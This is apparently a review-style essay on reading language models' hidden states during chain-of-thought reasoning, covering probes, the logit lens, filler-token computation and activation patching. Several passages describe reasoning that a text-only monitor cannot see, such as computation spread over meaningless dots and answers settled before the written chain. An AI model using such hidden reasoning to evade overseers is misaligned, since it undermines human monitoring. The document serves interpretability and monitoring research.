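Suppose a model has three layers. Layer 1 collects two numbers, layer 2 adds them, and layer 3 prepares the total for output. This model can do only one addition per pass, so when asked for 17+25+38+46, it writes the running totals, "42, 80, 126, so the answer is 126". The table shows the four columns that matter and leaves out the commas.

| | Last prompt token | "42" | "80" | "is" |
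|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | "42" | "80" | "126" | "126" |
| Layer 3 | 42 | 80 | 126 | 126 |
| Layer 2 | 17 + 25 = 42 | 42 + 38 = 80 | 80 + 46 = 126 | 126 |
| Layer 1 | 17 and 25 | 42 and 38 | 80 and 46 | 126, from the text |
| Embedding | prompt token | "42" | "80" | "is" |

The model can't finish the sum in the first column because the total 42 exists there only after layer 2, and the layer that adds has already run by then. Later columns would have the same problem if they read 42 from the hidden state. They can add to it only because the model generated 42 as a token, so it is available from the first layer.

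An analyst who reads only the last column finds 126 from layer 1 onwards, with no trace of 42, 80 or any addition. The answer settles early and with low entropy, as an easy word does. If the model had written 81 instead of 80, it would have gone on to write 127 and then copied it in the last column with equally low entropy. So for a predictor that reads only the answer token, the mistake is already part of the input.

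Real models have many more layers and can add several numbers at once, as Mamidanna and colleagues found in Llama 3, so they might well do this sum without writing anything. The argument also covers only what a chain of thought makes possible. A model could work out the answer before it starts writing, in which case the chain would present work already done.

### When the answer becomes readable

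In *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models solve short systems of equations before or while writing out their reasoning. A typical prompt is "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?", and every value is a single digit. After three worked examples, the models wrote out the equations one by one and solved nearly all of them. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each combination of variable, layer and token position, using 10,000 problems. They counted a value as solved at the first position where any layer's probe passed 90% accuracy on 2,000 other problems.

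In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes read B, which takes one addition, with 99.7% accuracy before the chain began. They read A, which depends on B, with at most 54.7% accuracy before the chain and 100% during it. Accuracy for A passed the threshold while the model was restating "A=1+B", after it had written "B=5" and two equations before it wrote "A=6". In the published comparison of nine models, accuracy passed the threshold before the chain in eight models for B and in none for A.

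This fits the serial argument, but the depth limit can't be the whole explanation, because two single-digit additions should fit easily into 28 layers. The model may have learned to do the second addition in the chain, which the worked examples encourage. The boundary is also less sharp than it sounds, since 54.7% is far above chance. Part of that accuracy may come from constraints on the answer: if A=7+B and every value is a single digit, A must be 7, 8 or 9, so a probe that could read only the 7 would be right about a third of the time.

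Kudo and colleagues then replaced the states where B was readable with states from a problem with a different B. The final answer changed to match the new B in all 2,000 test problems, while patching the positions just after those states changed nothing. But when they patched the same states and forced the model to write the original problem's chain, the final answer always agreed with the chain. The early value of B therefore seems to affect the answer through what the model writes. The test was somewhat one-sided, because the prompt still contained the original equation, so both the prompt and the chain conflicted with the patched states.

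Some problems included a variable that the answer didn't need. Qwen2.5-7B computed its value anyway, and the probes read it with 99.1% accuracy before the reasoning chain but no more than 34.5% during it. So a probe can read a value early even if the reasoning that follows doesn't use it.

### How far ahead the states reach

Larger and more varied problems give a similar picture. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tried to predict the rest of a chain of thought from each hidden state along it. Their method, Tele-Lens, puts a small trained network before the model's own unembedding:

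TeleLens(l) = softmax(W_U · B(l) · GELU(A(l) · (h(l) + e(δ))))

The matrix A(l) compresses the state to 256 numbers, GELU is a smooth function that suppresses negative values, and B(l) restores the original length. The vector e(δ) specifies how many tokens ahead to predict, from one to eight. The researchers trained other versions to predict the final answer or the length of the chain. As with the tuned lens, a trained nonlinear lens might supply some of the answer itself, but this matters less here because the main findings are failures to predict.

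The researchers used Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen2.5 model they had trained with reinforcement learning on the twelve tasks. In the Parity task, the model has to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times, and it counts through the sequence in its chain of thought. With one digit left to count, the Tele-Lens gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, which is close to chance. Right after the last digit, the probability was 0.94 in Qwen3-32B and 0.97 in the smaller model. The last digit was already in the prompt, so the models could have worked out the answer one step earlier, but the lens showed no sign that they did. Without a chain of thought, they answered Parity questions almost at random.

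On questions about general knowledge and common sense, the final answer was partly readable from the first few tokens of the chain. But on almost every task, this early reading was less accurate than the answer the model gave when it had to reply without a chain. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early states contain a rough impression of the answer rather than a plan for reaching it. The comparison doesn't quite prove this, because at the first token of a chain the model isn't preparing to answer yet, so its state may not include everything it could compute if it had to answer immediately.

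A probe that predicts the length of a reasoning chain can make the model seem to plan further ahead than it does. The predictions were accurate on Parity, where longer sequences take longer to count, but failed on a graph path task, where the chain's length depends on the distance between two points rather than on the length of the prompt.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a comparable difference between tasks in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Probes could identify the final answer well before a text-only monitor could, especially on easy MMLU questions. The effect was weaker on the difficult science questions in GPQA-Diamond. Using the probe to stop early saved up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Much of the chain for an easy question may therefore add nothing to the answer, while harder questions seem to need more of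 it.

A probe may also succeed only because the model is about to write the answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates the signal that the model is about to write the answer from a signal for the final answer itself. This matters most near the end of a reasoning chain, where both signals are likely to be strong.

### Hidden reasoning over dots

Meaningless tokens can help some models answer questions, which wouldn't happen if reasoning took place only in written steps. Brauer and colleagues tested this by inserting dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and the word "Answer:". A 2023 study had found no benefit from dots in the commercial models of the time, but two newer open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, did better with them.

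| Task | DeepSeek V3, without / with filler | Kimi K2, without / with filler |
|---|---|---|
| System of equations | 31% / 61% | 18% / 36% |
| Sum of two recalled facts | 21% / 24% | 27% / 35% |
| Letter in the name of a city or element | 61% / 70% | 69% / 75% |

The kind of filler made little difference, although scrambled sequences helped less. Filler helped a 480-billion-parameter Qwen3 model only on the letter task, where its score rose from 43% to 47%. Filler can also help when the model writes it. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, solved 28.7% of the equation problems without filler and 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots.

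These gains are consistent with the serial argument. The dots add columns, which allow more computation in parallel. But a dot is the same whatever the model has worked out so far, so it carries no result back to the bottom of the stack, and the longest path from question to answer still crosses only about 60 layers. A written intermediate result does carry that information back, so it adds depth as well as columns.

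Readings at every layer and position are consistent with this. Each equation problem requires four dependent steps. Without filler, the logit lens showed the intermediate values at successive depths in the token position that produced the answer. With 25 filler dots, the values appeared in the same order by depth but were spread across the dots' positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared in the readings just before the model wrote it. Brauer and colleagues describe the comparison as a visual summary of one task, so it doesn't establish that the model uses different methods in the three cases.

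When the model had to add two recalled numbers, the first was most readable over the early filler tokens and the second over later ones. The total appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model was wrong, both numbers were still readable but the total was missing, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them. Monitoring only the text would show just the filler dots, and reading across layers only at the answer token would miss most of the steps.

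The filler columns also affect the answer. Brauer and colleagues replaced the stored keys and values at the filler positions with those from a matching problem. In sums with one recalled fact and 100 dots, the other problem's answer rose from about rank 96 to rank 11. It became the output in only 13% of cases, probably because the model could still read the original question. In sums of two facts, replacing only the 12 positions where the first number was most readable produced 93% of the rank shift from replacing the whole region, while replacing the other 41 had little effect.

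The researchers also tried to recover the hidden values without already knowing them. They applied the logit lens to the upper half of the layers at every filler position, subtracted the average over all problems, summed the scores, and gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model to interpret. The better of two interpreting models found the right values in 82–94% of correctly answered problems. This overstates how readable the numbers themselves are, because the interpreting model can also infer them from other words in the list, such as an atomic number from the name "tungsten". For sums of two facts in DeepSeek V3, the rate fell from 82% to 36% when the interpreting model was given only the numbers in the list. When both numbers were replaced by random ones and the other words were kept, it still found the correct pair in 39% of cases.

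The experiment covered only tasks whose intermediate values had names, and none of the models was trying to hide its work. Within those limits, it shows that reasoning can extend across tokens without being visible in them, so an analyst who relies on the written chain and reads hidden states only at the answer can miss part of the reasoning.

### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

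Predictors can also read the hidden state as the model generates its chain of reasoning. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained a probe to predict whether Qwen3-8B would solve a maths problem, and it reached an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. The probe is a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden states, averaged over the latest four tokens. A predictor combining next-token entropy and length reached at most 0.59 at eight tokens.

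David interprets this as an early self-assessment by the model. But after four tokens, the model has hardly begun to reason, while its hidden state can already draw on the entire question, so the probe could score well by detecting easy questions. The model solved 85.1% of the 750 easy problems David used and 32.1% of the 750 hard ones. From these figures, we can calculate how well a predictor would do if it used only the group each problem came from.

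About 73% of the right answers are to easy problems, and 82% of the wrong answers are to hard ones. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the right one therefore comes from the easy group and the wrong one from the hard group 59.5% of the time. Both come from the same group 35.5% of the time, and these ties count as half. The easy/hard label alone therefore has an AUROC of 0.595 + 0.355/2, or 0.77, and achieves most of the probe's advantage over chance.

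The probe's AUROC was 0.77 within the easy group and 0.72 within the hard group. Both are clearly better than chance, but each group combines two of the dataset's difficulty levels, and problems also differ within a level. The test set has only 300 problems, so the easy group probably includes only about 22 wrong answers. The study also used only one answer per problem, generated without random sampling, so it can't show whether the probe distinguishes a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same problem.

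A further problem is that David stopped every output at 512 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model, and 566 of the 1,500 chains were still unfinished at that point. The model got about 620 problems wrong. David doesn't say whether unfinished answers counted as wrong. If they did, most of the errors could be chains that reached the limit, in which case the probe would largely be predicting length. The study also used only the last layer, although Xu and colleagues found that the final answer was most readable between the middle and the top of the stack.

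### Following correctness along the chain

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) probed models after they had generated more of their reasoning. Reasoning models often reach several candidate answers in one chain, so the researchers split each chain at words such as "wait" and "alternatively" and used another language model to judge whether each candidate answer was correct. They then trained a small network to predict that judgement from the last layer's state at the end of each part. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the AUROC was 0.84 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.67 on logic questions.

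Before the model had written its next candidate answer, the probe could also predict whether that answer would be right. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a part, 69% at the halfway point and 74% near the end, and peaked at 79%. Most of the gain came at the beginning and just before the answer. The early accuracy may again come from the question, while the late rise more likely depends on the reasoning. The late rise resembles the jump that Xu and colleagues found but is much less abrupt.

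Stopping the model when the probe's confidence was high saved up to 24% of tokens without reducing accuracy. The probe transferred well between sets of maths problems but poorly to other subjects. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on GSM8K, it scored 0.80 on MATH but only 0.56 on logic questions.

Even a good probe can be unreliable when read at a single token. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) ran a probe at every token of the chains written by seven reasoning models. On a scale from 0 to 1, its readings changed by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next. Keeping the highest value so far in each of the probe's internal features produced a stable curve. For predicting harmful replies, this kind of pooling raised the average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.93. Most of the detailed results concern harmful replies, but the probe's scores for right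 and wrong maths answers also began to separate during the chain.

Averaging over a whole chain can obscure the few tokens that best predict whether the answer is correct. Xu and colleagues found that the output probabilities of the 100 least likely tokens predicted correctness better than the average over the whole chain, which was over 7,000 tokens long. For Qwen3-32B, this raised the average AUROC from 0.72 to 0.78. Selecting tokens by entropy in the same way also helped on average but lowered the score on MATH from 0.92 to 0.70. With the smaller model, using the five positions where the Tele-Lens was most certain of the final answer gave an average of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for the best output measure. Those positions are mostly near the end of the chain, so this method is more useful for checking a finished chain than for detecting errors early.

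### Finding the step that went wrong

A more useful predictor would identify the step where the reasoning failed, so the model could go back and try again. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tests whether hidden states can be used to find that step in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It uses 144,000 reasoning chains per model on hard maths problems and divides each chain into steps of at least 400 tokens.

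To find where a wrong chain failed, they went back to roughly every second step and let the model finish from there 8 or 16 times. A chain is beyond recovery once the success rate is at most 10% at that step and at every later one they checked. Suppose the rates along a chain are 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0.5, 0 and 0. The chain fails at the fifth checkpoint, because the 0 at the third comes before a 0.5. This procedure divides wrong chains into three types:

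- In a capability gap, the model has almost no chance even before the first step.
- A derailed chain (the researchers' term is PIT) starts with a reasonable chance and loses it along the way.
- A near miss could still have succeeded at every checkpoint.

The main probe predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Using the hidden states therefore improved AUROC by about 0.03 and 0.04, less than the 0.05 margin the researchers set in advance.

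The probe was also poor at flagging derailed chains, the errors that matter most here. With a cutoff of 0.5, it classified 81% of the larger model's derailed chains as correct, compared with 47% of its near misses. A second probe used the same hidden states but was trained on the success rates, and it gave derailed chains lower scores than near misses. The two probes' training differed in several ways, so a difference in scores between types of error can come from the probe's design rather than from the model.

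To find the step where a chain failed, the researchers trained a probe on the steps where chains had derailed and applied it to the whole finished chain. They compared it with a rule that always picks a step at the same fraction of the chain's length. This rule is a stronger baseline than it may seem, because chains tend to derail late, at a median of 70% of the way through for the smaller model. The rule came within two steps of the failed step in 46.9% of cases, and the probe did so in 46.3%. The probe didn't beat the rule in any of ten training runs. Averaging several probes gave an advantage of 2.6 points, but only with one of the two training settings. For the larger model, the researchers tested only a probe trained on success rates, and it did worse than the rule.

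Hidden states may still contain information about where reasoning fails. The probes used only layers 23 and 24, and for about half of the chains, the position read for the final step belonged to an earlier one. The labels are also noisy because each step had few attempts, which limits how well any predictor could score. Still, an operator who wants to know where a chain failed has no good reason yet to prefer these probes to a rule based on length.

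### Reading depth and token time together

An analyst can read all layers across all generated tokens, instead of following one layer across tokens or one token across layers. Kudo and colleagues did this with probes, and Brauer and colleagues did it with the logit lens. The deep-thinking ratio combines layers and tokens more crudely, by counting the tokens in a reasoning chain whose predictions settle in late layers.

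In the earlier sum, the model has written "42" and is about to add 38. A full grid of readings would show that 42 is present both in the text and in the hidden states, but not which of them the next step uses. A researcher could test this by changing either the written token or the hidden states in the previous column and seeing what the model writes next.

| Change | Next total if the model uses the written token | If it uses the earlier hidden states | If it recalculates from the prompt |
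|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "42" with "52" in the text only | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| Keep "42" and patch the earlier states from a run with 52 | 80 | 90 | 80 |

A total of 90 after the first change would mean that the model relied on the written token, and 90 after the second would mean that it relied on the hidden states. If both changes gave 80, the model would probably be recalculating. The second row resembles Kudo and colleagues' test with a forced chain, where the answer followed the text. Repeating the patch one layer at a time would also show the last layer at which the hidden value still affects the total.

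Researchers already have methods for testing individual cells. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) studies questions that require several facts. It copies the state at position t and layer l from a run with a corrupted input into a normal run, and measures the loss of probability for the correct answer:

effect(t, l) = p(correct answer, normal run) − p(correct answer, patched run)

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) copies in the opposite direction to find out which states help. It saves the states at every layer and token of a written chain of thought for a grade-school maths problem, then puts one of them into the last position of another prompt and lets the model continue. If the model solves the problem, that state contained information useful for the solution, though the original chain may not have used it.

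The main difficulty is the number of hidden states to test. A 32-layer model that writes 5,000 tokens produces 160,000 of them, and each patch requires a new run. With so many attempts, some patches will lead to the right answer by luck, so researchers need to choose most of the hidden states in advance. The text could guide this choice. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden insights occurred almost entirely in replies where the probe's estimate of the answer also shifted sharply, so those moments are good places to start.

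It is still uncertain whether reading several layers improves prediction over reading one. Chrabąszcz and colleagues' probe combined several layers at every token but did only slightly better than single-layer probes. A convincing test would compare three classifiers on repeated attempts at the same questions: one using only the text, one using a single layer along the reasoning chain, and one using all layers along the chain. If using all layers did no better than using one, a decoding-time predictor could follow the reasoning from token to token with a single layer.
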